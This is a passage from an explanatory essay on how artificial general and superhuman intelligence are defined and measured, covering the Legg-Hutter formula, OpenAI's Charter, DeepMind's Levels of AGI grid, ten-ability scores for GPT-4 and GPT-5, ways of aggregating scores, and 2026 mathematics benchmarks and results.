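Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- **π** is the agent, described as a rule that chooses each action from everything the agent has observed so far.
- **μ** is an environment, such as a maze or a card game, which answers each action with an observation and a reward.
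- **E** is the set of all computable environments, meaning those that a computer program could simulate.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- **K(μ)** is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment.
- **Υ(π)** is the agent's score.

Each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. Because the weights are unequal, the no-free-lunch theorem does not imply that every agent gets the same score.

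The measure sets no score above which an agent counts as generally intelligent. Deep Blue would score almost nothing, because it can act in only one environment, and describing the rules of chess takes a fairly long program. An agent that found patterns quickly in thousands of simple environments would score well even if it could not hold a conversation. Nobody knows what a person would score. Most short programs produce nothing that resembles human life, and researchers can only approximate the sum, because no procedure can calculate K for every environment.

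A deeper objection is that K depends on the reference machine, the computer or programming language in which the shortest program runs. Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a card game. One language describes the maze in 3 bits and the card game in 10, and another does the reverse. One agent earns 0.9 in the maze and 0.1 at cards, while the other earns 0.1 in the maze and 0.9 at cards.

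| | First language | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the maze | 1/8 | 1/1,024 |
| Weight of the card game | 1/1,024 | 1/8 |
| Score of the agent that is good at mazes | 0.113 | 0.013 |
| Score of the agent that is good at cards | 0.013 | 0.113 |

Changing the reference machine can therefore change how the same agents rank. The usual defence is that K can shift by at most the length of a program that translates one machine's language into the other's. But a translator of only 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of about a million, and real translators are longer. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that any computable agent can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the reference machine is odd enough. We could agree to use a simple, ordinary machine, but the formula includes no criterion for which machines are ordinary.

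### Most economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 Charter takes the opposite approach and defines AGI only in terms of human jobs, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system that could take over most occupations and do them better would meet this definition. An assistant that doubled every accountant's output would not be autonomous enough if accountants still had to direct and check it.

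*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that the Charter uses human workers as the standard but doesn't specify which occupations count or how much supervision, time and money the system may use. "Most" is also ambiguous. If a third of a country's wages pays for physical work, and a system without a body outperforms people at 70% of the rest, it covers about 47% of all paid work. That is less than "most", but the system would pass with 70% if only desk work counted.

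How a question describes job loss can change forecasts by decades. In surveys that the same article cites, AI experts' median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers was 2047. Their median date for the full automation of labour, which sounds nearly the same, was 2116.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) objects to using money as the measure. It notes that the iPhone earned billions without being generally intelligent, and that OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly treated AGI as an AI that can generate 100 billion dollars in profit. The Charter's wording is better than a profit target because it at least requires the system to do the work, but it still depends on prices as well as ability. Offices once paid people to do arithmetic by hand, but that work lost its economic value when machines could do it for almost nothing. If the same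 happened to other work, a system could take over one profession after another while the remaining human work still made up most of what people paid for.

### The Levels of AGI grid

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold with a grid. One axis is generality, with separate columns for narrow systems and for those that handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The other axis is performance. Above a level for software with no AI, the grid has five levels, shown here with the examples from 2023:

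| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and similar chatbots |
| Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Voice assistants; language models writing short essays or simple code | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammar checkers | None |
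| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None |
| Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold | None |

*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) says the grid places language models at Emerging AGI, while *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) says it places them at competent narrow AI. The grid allows both placements, because a language model could match a skilled adult at short essays but be only somewhat better than an unskilled person across the whole range of tasks.

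Morris and colleagues thought that Competent AGI came closest to what most people meant by AGI. This level is more demanding than it sounds because the comparison is with the median skilled adult, which means the median translator in translation and the median tax adviser in tax law. A system that reached that standard in most fields would be competent in more professions than any person has learned. A system that only matched unskilled people at everything would be at a lower level, Emerging AGI, although many readers would call it human-level.

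The framework does not specify how many tasks a Competent system may be weak at. It describes what a good set of tests should include but doesn't supply one, so two laboratories could give the same model different levels and both claim to have followed the grid. It is clear about autonomy, which it treats as a separate scale for how people and the system share the work. A system could therefore be Competent and still wait for instructions, which would disqualify it under the Charter.

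### Ten human abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues supply the tasks that the grid lacks. In October 2025 they defined AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as a well-educated adult's. They took their list of ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over a century by studying which test results rise and fall together. Each ability is worth ten points, and a total of 100 counts as AGI.

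| Ability | An example of what the tests ask | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | What happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
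| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses of a pencil; answer questions without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Pick out a shape after someone has rotated it | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two invented words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy a text or react to a signal quickly | 3 | 3 |
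| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Many of these tasks are easy for people, which is why the scores look so different from a language model's exam results. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but none for storing new memories. It could use information within a conversation but did not retain what it learned for the next one. In retrieval, it produced ideas fluently but got none of the four points for avoiding invented facts. One example question is about Napoleon's strategy in his South African campaign, and the correct answer is that he never fought there.

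Developers can hide some of these gaps by giving a model a very long working memory, so that it can reread old material, or a search engine, so that it doesn't have to rely on recall. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and say they create a brittle illusion of generality. That seems too harsh for some cases. People also keep diaries and look things up, and we don't consider historians less intelligent for using an archive. The objection is stronger for tasks that build on weeks of experience, because a person would have absorbed the lessons, while a model would have to reread everything, which becomes slow and expensive.

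The scoring also fits real people awkwardly. A blind mathematician would lose the ten points for vision and the four for visual working memory, but nobody would conclude that she lacked general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 100 requires mastering every ability on the list, and that an ordinary college education would not be enough. So a machine can score below 100 and still be about as versatile as many well-educated adults.

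These scores are now mainly of historical interest. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' web page for the test still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, although companies had released several stronger models. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) argue that ordinary research and engineering will close most of the remaining gaps. Khoja, who also helped write the definition, gave a 50% chance that some system will score at least 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later said that newer models had made him more confident.

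A straight line through the two published scores would also reach 95 in the second half of 2028. But two scores are weak evidence for a trend, and progress was uneven. Memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not improve between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and they account for 23 of the 43 points GPT-5 lacked.

### Adding up an uneven profile

The total of 57 is a sum, so ten points for mathematics can make up for zero in memory. A single number leaves out less about people, because those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. A machine's abilities need not rise together in this way.

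Other ways of combining the scores give very different results. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. The minimum counts only the lowest score, on the theory that a system's weakest ability limits what it can do overall. The table shows the results of each rule, as percentages of full marks, for GPT-5's published scores and for an imaginary version that scores three points in memory storage and is otherwise unchanged.

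| Rule | GPT-5 as published | With 3 points for memory storage |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (adding up) | 57 | 60 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 54 |
| Minimum | 0 | 30 |

Adding the scores shows a slight improvement in the imaginary model, while taking their geometric mean raises it from zero to more than half of the human standard. The same new ability can therefore look like a small step or a breakthrough, depending on how we combine the scores.

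Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, avoids picking one rule by using a whole family of averages:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

The ten scores are s₁ to s₁₀, and p sets how far a strength can compensate for a weakness. At p = 1 the formula is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. As p falls without limit, the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. This gives GPT-4 7% and GPT-5 24%, compared with 27% and 58% from simply adding his version of the scores.

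He reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, even though one of its scores is zero, because he puts a small floor under every score to keep the mean from being zero. With a floor of one millionth of full marks, GPT-5's published scores give about 15%. Raising the floor to 1% gives 39%, and lowering it to a billionth gives 8%, so the 16% depends more on the floor than on the model. The combined 24% is less sensitive to the floor and would fall only to about 22% with a true zero.

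Fourati supports his measure by noting that 24% is close to the scores of two versions of GPT-5 on the second ARC test, about 18% and 10%. This is weak support, because percentages on different tests have no fixed relation to each other. His argument that some weaknesses limit everything else is better. Hendrycks and colleagues make the same point when they warn that a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia. A system with nine perfect scores and one zero would score below 40% on Fourati's measure.

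After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no lasting memories of new facts or events, yet he scored above average on intelligence tests. A scoring rule that gave him zero for general intelligence would be absurd. But he depended on other people's care for the rest of his life, so a rule that barely lowered his score for the memory loss would also miss something important.

The result of a strict rule also depends on how finely the tester divides the abilities. Fourati shows that if we also use geometric means *within* each ability, GPT-5's 70% for reasoning falls to 19% or 5%, depending on the weights. With true zeros at both levels, a professor who was completely tone-deaf would get zero for musical judgement, therefore zero for hearing, and therefore zero overall. If the abilities are divided finely enough, everyone will score zero on at least one. Justifying a strict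 rule therefore requires an argument that each ability on the list is essential, which depends on what the system has to do.

### Has general intelligence already arrived?

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in *Nature*, answer that it has. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they hold that "by reasonable standards" we already have machines that are generally intelligent, and that no single test is definitive. They prefer to judge a machine as we judge one another, by accumulating evidence. Erika Johnson, who summarised the article for the University of California, describes three tiers:

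- The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- The expert tier requires gold-medal results in olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

Chen and colleagues say that the best language models have reached the first two. They add that general intelligence does not require superintelligence or many of the features of human thought. Their case is strongest where critics ask for more than people can deliver. A person who has never made a revolutionary discovery, or who sometimes misremembers a fact, is still considered generally intelligent.

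In the sharpest reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that claims that AGI has arrived confuse high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world. The preprint behind their reply, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*, acknowledges that language models have in some cases solved open problems in mathematics, so the disagreement is partly about what good performance shows. *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026) summarises Capraro's objections that arrival claims replace robustness and reliability with agreement on benchmarks, that a benchmark score is different from coping with novelty, and that the same answer can come from completely different processes.

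Experiments can examine the point about novelty. Testers can rephrase the questions or change the details, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, and see whether the scores hold. The point about processes is harder to test directly. A calculator and a child may both answer 56 when asked for seven times eight, but only the child might also work out how many eggs fill seven boxes of eight. The process matters here because it affects whether they can answer the next question. If a machine kept handling new questions of every kind, its unusual process would be a poor reason to deny that it was general.

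Some critics would still deny that AGI has arrived. Vannacci, in *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, objects that human minds and language models are not directly comparable systems. People designed the models and know the principle on which they work, while the human mind is a natural phenomenon and the original source of our concept of intelligence. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, says that the claim that AGI has arrived rests on functionalism, the theory that a mind is defined by what it does. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that AGI is impossible because mathematics cannot adequately model the kind of system that would have to be reproduced.

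These objections concern what a mind is, which may not matter to a forecast of the singularity. If a machine designs a better chip, the chip works whether or not the machine had thoughts. The impossibility argument would matter more if it included a specific task that no machine could ever do, because forecasters could then ask whether the singularity depended on that task.

*Turing cycles* (2026), a philosopher's blog post, gives the most useful short answer. It describes human-level intelligence as a mix of related abilities, so the answer to the question in the *Nature* headline is yes in one sense and no in another.

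The two senses are easily confused, as two uses of the word "competent" show. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* reports that a first stage of AGI has arrived, in which AI works within a specific domain under close supervision. In the *Levels of AGI* grid, Competent AGI must perform at least as well as the median skilled adult across a wide range of tasks. A customer-service system that a manager checked every hour could fit Forrester's description but would count as narrow on the grid.

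### One system and several verdicts

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (June 2026) offers a way to check whether independent judges could apply each definition of general intelligence, rather than choosing one. To apply a definition, judges need a test that a system could fail, a required breadth fixed before anyone sees the results, a clear position on autonomy, a stated standard of comparison, and rules that stay comparable over time. A separate audit covers who wrote the definition, who profits from a verdict, and who may change the rules.

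People often argue that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult at many intellectual tasks. The article then assesses this argument under each kind of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025.

| Definition | Verdict on the same systems | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Better than people at a chosen set of tasks | Can pass | The systems win if one accepts the chosen tasks as broad enough |
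| The Charter's economic definition | Undecided | It needs evidence that AI can replace most labour |
| *Levels of AGI* | Fails at Competent | The grid placed the systems it covered at Emerging |
| Ten human abilities | Fails | The systems lack long-term memory and other basic abilities |
| Efficiency of learning | Fails | The best entry in the 2025 ARC contest solved 24% of the puzzles |

Much of the argument's appeal comes from the phrase "well-educated adult", which suggests the full range of such a person's abilities. But the comparison covers only tasks where the machine does well. A forklift outperforms a well-educated adult at many kinds of lifting, yet it lacks most of an adult's other physical abilities.

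One person chose the definitions, wrote the scoring rules and applied them, so the procedure still needs independent trials. Some verdicts are also out of date, most clearly the ARC result, since GPT-6 Astra later did well on the newer ARC games. Even with newer results, the verdict depends on the definition chosen, because a model could now pass on learning efficiency and still fail on memory.

### Which definition each singularity argument needs

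Good's definition and Vinge's 2010 talk set the strictest standard, because both require a machine to exceed humans in every ability. A machine with full marks in nine of the ten scored abilities would still fall short if it were only human-level in the tenth. Even if an arrival claim like Chen and colleagues' is correct, the system it describes would therefore not meet either standard.

Kurzweil needs something closer to the well-educated adult, but his two descriptions of 2029 differ on whether the machine needs lasting memory. A machine without it might win his bet, because a two-hour text conversation can fit into a model's working memory and the judges cannot come back the next day to ask what it remembers. But it would not meet his other description, a computer that can do anything a human can do, because it would have to relearn a job every day. The merger depends on memory even more.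 If the artificial part of an extended neocortex kept nothing, people would lose whatever they had learned with it, and by Kurzweil's figures that part would make up more than 99.9% of the connected mind.

The same gap in memory may matter less to a loop confined to AI research. Researchers already record their work in code, data and laboratory notes, which an AI can read at the start of each session. Developers can also train each new model on what its predecessors found, which preserves the knowledge even though no single model remembers acquiring it. Poor memory would still make each turn of the loop slower and more expensive, because a research project lasts for months and much of what a good researcher learns from failed experiments never gets into the notes. It might also block projects whose history was too long to reread.

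Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AGI from "Recursive AI", a system that can carry out all of AI research and development without human input. They say that strategically important kinds of AI can arrive before or after AGI. A system could qualify as Recursive AI with no points for hearing and few for vision.

A high total would not show that general intelligence had arrived, either. The ten abilities deliberately exclude professional know-how, and full marks in mathematics did not make GPT-5 able to direct research. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* lists novel research among the important skills at which models were still weaker than human experts. The most relevant definition for the loop may be the Charter's, applied to one occupation: a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at AI research.

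## What would count as superhuman intelligence

Whether a system counts as superhuman depends on the human standard it is compared with, and writers on the singularity use several standards. The table shows what each would require in mathematics.

| Human standard | Where it comes from | What a machine would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| The best individual, in every activity | Good's ultraintelligent machine | Far surpass the best living mathematician, and the best person in every other field too |
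| People in general, in nearly every field | Bostrom's definition of superintelligence | Far surpass the best mathematicians, though it could lose to people in a few other fields |
| An organisation | The objection that companies, not individuals, design computers | Achieve more than a whole mathematics institute |
| All of humanity | Kurzweil's comparison for 2045, which counts computing capacity | Achieve more than every mathematician alive, working together |

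In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines superintelligence as a mind that greatly exceeds human performance in "virtually all domains of interest". The word "virtually" makes this standard slightly easier to meet than Good's, because a machine could still qualify if it fell short in a few domains. Neither Good nor Bostrom says how large the lead must be.

In chess, the best individual can be a higher standard than a crowd. In 1999 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, won a game over the Internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move. But no individual could run a vaccine trial in twenty countries, so the organisation is the only sensible comparison for that kind of work.

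Any comparison also needs a time limit for each side. A machine that proves a theorem in three hours may look superhuman compared with a mathematician who has three hours, but ordinary compared with one who has three years.

### Bostrom's three forms

Bostrom describes three ways in which a mind could be superintelligent:

- **Speed:** it does everything a human mind can do, but much faster.
- **Collective:** it consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation across many general fields.
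- **Quality:** it is at least as fast as a human mind and much better in kind.

Speed superintelligence corresponds to Vinge's weak superhumanity, and quality superintelligence to his strong superhumanity. Collective superintelligence matches neither, though it resembles Vinge's idea of a computer network that "wakes up" together with its users.

Suppose a project would take one person 1,000 working days. A mind 1,000 times faster would finish it in one day. A thousand minds at normal speed could match that only if the work divides into 1,000 independent parts. If a tenth of it has to happen in sequence, the group needs about 101 days. If the project depends on an idea that no human-level mind would have, the faster mind and the group may both never finish, and only the quality form of superhuman intelligence would help.

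Bostrom's definition of collective superintelligence also addresses a problem in Vinge's account, under which companies and humanity as a whole may already count as superhuman. Bostrom compares the group with the best that exists *now*, so today's institutions cannot qualify. But this makes the standard depend on the date. Today's scientific community might count as a collective superintelligence if compared with the institutions of 1600.

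He argues that each form could eventually build the other two, so the differences matter most at the beginning. That is plausible if fast or numerous human-level minds would sooner or later discover how to build a better kind of mind. Vinge's dog example gives a reason to doubt that speed alone would be enough.

A recent mathematical result shows how hard it can be to tell the forms apart. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that 10,000 AI agents, directed by its mathematicians, had solved a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The agents found that the equations can develop a mathematical singularity in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says the question had been open for roughly 90 years.

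The announcement alone does not show whether the agents succeeded because each was an exceptional mathematician or because there were 10,000 of them. Since a large group did the work, the research community is a fairer comparison than a single mathematician. The human contribution is also disputed. Two mathematicians who were working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had gained access to their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this.

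### Tests that people write

Most tests of AI have an answer key, so somebody must already know the answers. Once a system gets nearly everything right, the test can no longer distinguish it from a better system. Vinge wrote in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get the top score on any written intelligence test.

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of mathematics problems. When it launched in July 2025, the best AI model scored about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the only problem no AI had yet solved. That month, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated.

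The two scores come from different versions of the test. The original had 50 problems, and the corrected version, which Epoch AI published in June 2026, has 43. It was part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The corrections probably raised scores somewhat, but they cannot explain most of a rise this large.

Errors in a test's answer key do little harm while models fail nearly every question, but they matter much more near the maximum score, where a system may lose marks for a correct answer because the key is wrong. To check whether this has happened, the examiners must solve the problem again, and they may eventually be less able to do so than the system they are testing.

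The research organisation METR uses a measure called the time horizon, which has no maximum, unlike a percentage score. METR times skilled people on a set of computer tasks and gives the same tasks to a model. Models tend to fail more often on tasks that take people longer. The time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours, even if the model itself needs only five minutes.

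Ord notes that the tasks METR uses for this measure take humans at most 16 hours, and that METR says its current tasks cannot measure longer horizons. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR could therefore say only that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. In a June post about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR said its own figures were not robust.

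METR could write longer tasks, but timing people on them is expensive. Having three people attempt each of fifty month-long tasks would take twelve and a half person-years of skilled work. The scale also can't include tasks that no person could ever finish, however much money is spent, because those tasks have no human completion time.

### Chess ratings and the choice of scale

Even a measure of ability with no ceiling may not show how *much* better one system is than another. In chess, strength is usually measured in Elo points, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts only how often each will win. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1.

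Suppose a chess program starts level with a human opponent whose strength never changes, and then gains 100 points a year. Each year's gain multiplies its odds of winning by 10^(100/400), or about 1.8. If we ignore draws, its progress looks like this:

| Years | Lead in Elo points | Odds of winning | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
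| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

On a graph, the points form a straight line, the odds grow exponentially, and the percentage of games won flattens out below 100%. Someone could therefore use the same twelve years to argue that progress is steady, explosive or nearly stopped.

Ord explains that an Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, in which the odds of one player beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. When papers report that chess programs have improved only linearly, that result therefore depends on the scale as well as on the programs. He sees the same problem in measures of overall AI progress, where researchers also disagree about which scale is natural, or whether any is.

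Elo ratings have a great advantage for measuring superhuman ability because programs can play each other, so their ratings could keep rising long after people could no longer beat them. The method extends to anything two systems can compete at, such as attacking and defending a computer network. It is much less useful for history or medicine, where there is no opponent to beat.

### When a measure reaches infinity

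Some conclusions do not depend on the choice of scale, including whether growth reaches a finite-time singularity on these two scales. If a chess program's strength grew without limit as a certain date approached, its Elo rating would too, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit.

This does not hold for every pair of measures. Ord's example is the average time between failures, which engineers use to measure reliability. A bookkeeping system that makes a mistake in one working hour out of every 100 would average 100 hours between mistakes.

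| Hours without a mistake | Average time between mistakes |
|---|---|
| 99% | 100 hours |
| 99.9% | 1,000 hours |
| 99.99% | 10,000 hours |
| 100% | Infinite |

The right-hand column goes to infinity as the system improves by one percentage point, to perfect reliability at bookkeeping. That would be useful, but it would not make the system infinitely intelligent. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics for a singularity that results from the choice of measurement and disappears under a different one.

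He argues that METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like the time between failures. An infinite horizon would mean that a model could do the kinds of task METR tests, at any length, without failing. The model might still be poor at learning on the job, learning from few examples or thinking creatively. Another system might also be far better at the skills METR tests, solving much harder problems with much less computing power.

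Ord's argument also applies to effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by software efficiency. Infinite effective compute would solve many problems, but the resulting system might still not surpass people at everything. Much recent progress has come from training models on tasks that a program can mark automatically, and progress may level off on tasks that can't be marked this way. Forecasters therefore need to check what a sharply rising curve measures before treating it as evidence of a superhuman mind.

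### Problems that nobody has solved

An examiner can remove the human ceiling from a test by setting questions that no person has answered. Adamczewski, of Epoch AI, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom did this in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) with 68 conjectures that Paul Erdős posed or studied. Bloom chose them from 652 open problems on a website he runs. Each had to be a problem whose solution, if a person found it, would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

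Since there is no answer key, a model must write its solution in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The model may prove or disprove the conjecture. The checking program then verifies that the proof is valid, concerns exactly the original conjecture, and assumes nothing beyond Lean's standard axioms. Without these checks, a model could make the conjecture trivially true by redefining a word in it.

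In September 2026 Adamczewski and Bloom reported results for five models. Each model had one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. In further attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra brought its total to five. The computing for all the attempts cost more than $220,000.

One of the five was a 1931 conjecture by Erdős about sets of whole numbers in which every selection adds up to a different total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. The largest of four such numbers can be smaller than 8, since 3, 5, 6 and 7 also work. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in a set of *n* is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra disproved this by showing that, for any fraction one chooses, some large set has a largest number below that fraction of 2^n. Two of its four attempts succeeded,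 at costs of 405 and 1,384 dollars, so this result does not count towards its score of two.

A score of 3% on this test may be better evidence of superhuman ability than 97.6% on Tier 4. Mathematicians had given most of the Erdős problems a great deal of attention for decades, so even an outstanding mathematician with 72 hours for each would probably score zero. We also know from the score how often Astra failed. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that companies announce successes and not failures, which leaves outsiders unable to calculate a success rate.

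A problem can stay open because it is very hard or because few people have tried it. Bloom had previously criticised using his website to test AI because many of the problems AI had solved were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known methods. He chose the 68 problems to avoid such cases, though he accepts that some may still have surprisingly simple solutions.

Lean adds a bias in the other direction, since a model might find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, perhaps because Lean's library lacks a standard theorem the argument needs. An alternative is to use problems whose answer is an object that is hard to find but easy for a program to check. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a collection of such problems, grouped by how significant mathematicians think a solution would be. Adamczewski and Bloom object that most open problems require a general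 proof and have no such object. Epoch AI estimates that 10–40% of the problems in its collection cannot be solved in the required form.

Both tests measure how well a system solves problems that people have already stated. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that finding the right question is often the harder part of mathematical research. A system could solve all 68 conjectures and still be worse than Erdős at posing new ones.

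### Checking work beyond the reviewers

On 6 October 2026, a month after the Erdős results, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 mathematical problems, far more than mathematicians could quickly check. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the company withdrew three the next day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on.

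Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts related to his field, number theory. He considered seven relevant, and only one had a formal proof in Lean.

About 42% of the main results in the whole release had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results without a formal proof.

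Human referees would need a long time to check OpenAI's 722 manuscripts. In First Proof, another test of AI mathematics, 30 experts judged 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each. At that rate, the manuscripts would require about 1,400 to 2,200 referee reports. Some of those reports would be hard to write. Melissa Lee, a professor at Monash University, wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems.

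A Lean proof makes checking much easier. People still have to check that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof, which the computer checks. Mathematicians can therefore be confident that a result is true even if none of them could have found the proof or can yet follow it. Vinge expected superhuman minds to do useful work that people cannot fully understand, and this is a small, real example.

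But a formal proof does not show whether a result is important or how often the model fails. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives about 9%, but this is not a reliable success rate, because some published results may be wrong and the model may have solved other problems that OpenAI thought too minor to include. Sutherland has asked the company to publish the problems the model could not solve.

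Bloom's list offers a partial check on OpenAI's selection, because he chose his problems before the release. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a web page that tracks them, shows that 17 of the 68 had solutions by 29 October, many of them from OpenAI's manuscripts. Solutions to a quarter of a list of difficult problems are more impressive than many manuscripts on problems the company picked itself. But the result isn't comparable with Astra's two, because OpenAI did not work under Epoch AI's limits on time and money.

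Few fields can check answers the way Lean checks mathematical proofs. Engineers can test a new engine by running it, and doctors can test a drug by giving it to patients, though that takes years. But if a machine recommended a foreign policy that every expert thought foolish, nobody could try both the machine's policy and the experts' over the same twenty years and compare the results. In such fields, people may be unable to tell a superhuman judgement from a mistake.

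The same difficulty affects training. If training works best where a program can mark the answers, systems will tend to become superhuman first in the fields where people can most easily prove it. Tests could then overstate a system's general ability, because most of the evidence would come from its strongest fields.

### The present jagged profile

The strengths and weaknesses of AI in 2026 fit this pattern. Results improved very quickly in mathematics, where checking is easiest. In May, OpenAI announced one important result, a model's disproof of an Erdős conjecture about distances between points. In August it published ten more in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and two months later it published results on 372 problems. OpenAI chose which results to announce, but the solutions to the Erdős problems are hard to dismiss.

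Performance was uneven even within mathematics. Astra solved one of Bloom's conjectures in all six attempts, for as little as 47 dollars, but made no progress on most of the others. Adamczewski and Bloom count 172 completed attempts on 56 of them, without a solution. The writing in OpenAI's manuscripts also varied in quality. Roland Bauerschmidt, of New York University, told *Scientific American* that he would probably have deleted some of them if a stranger had emailed them to him.

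There is less evidence that AI systems fall below an ordinary adult in some abilities, and some of it is older. The clearest weakness is memory. In 2025, GPT-5 scored zero for storing new information. In August 2026, Ord still listed continual learning and learning from few examples among the skills that even a system with an infinite time horizon might lack.

Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results support the same conclusion, because the model did far better when its harness preserved its reasoning. Much of the weakness therefore seems to lie in how a model keeps and uses what it has worked out, and engineers can partly compensate for that from outside the model. Because the model behind OpenAI's manuscripts is unreleased, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has the same weakness.

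A system with this profile fails Good's standard, which allows no exceptions. Bostrom's standard is harder to apply because it permits a few weak domains, and memory could count as one of them. But poor memory makes almost any job that continues from one week to the next harder, such as running a school or treating a chronic illness. If we count those jobs instead, the system has many weaknesses and fails Bostrom's standard too.

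AI has arguably passed the highest standard in the table, that of humanity as a whole, in one small part of mathematics. It has solved Erdős problems that every mathematician who tried them, over several decades, had failed to solve. Yet models tested in the past year or so could still fall below an average adult at remembering what they had learned the day before.

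## Whether partial automation of AI research can sustain itself

An AI that proves hard theorems but forgets what it learned yesterday would take over some parts of AI research long before others. The growth equation for AI improving AI does not cover this period of partial automation, because it assumes that AI labour can already replace people in all of the research. As long as people still do some of the work, their speed may limit how fast the rest can advance.

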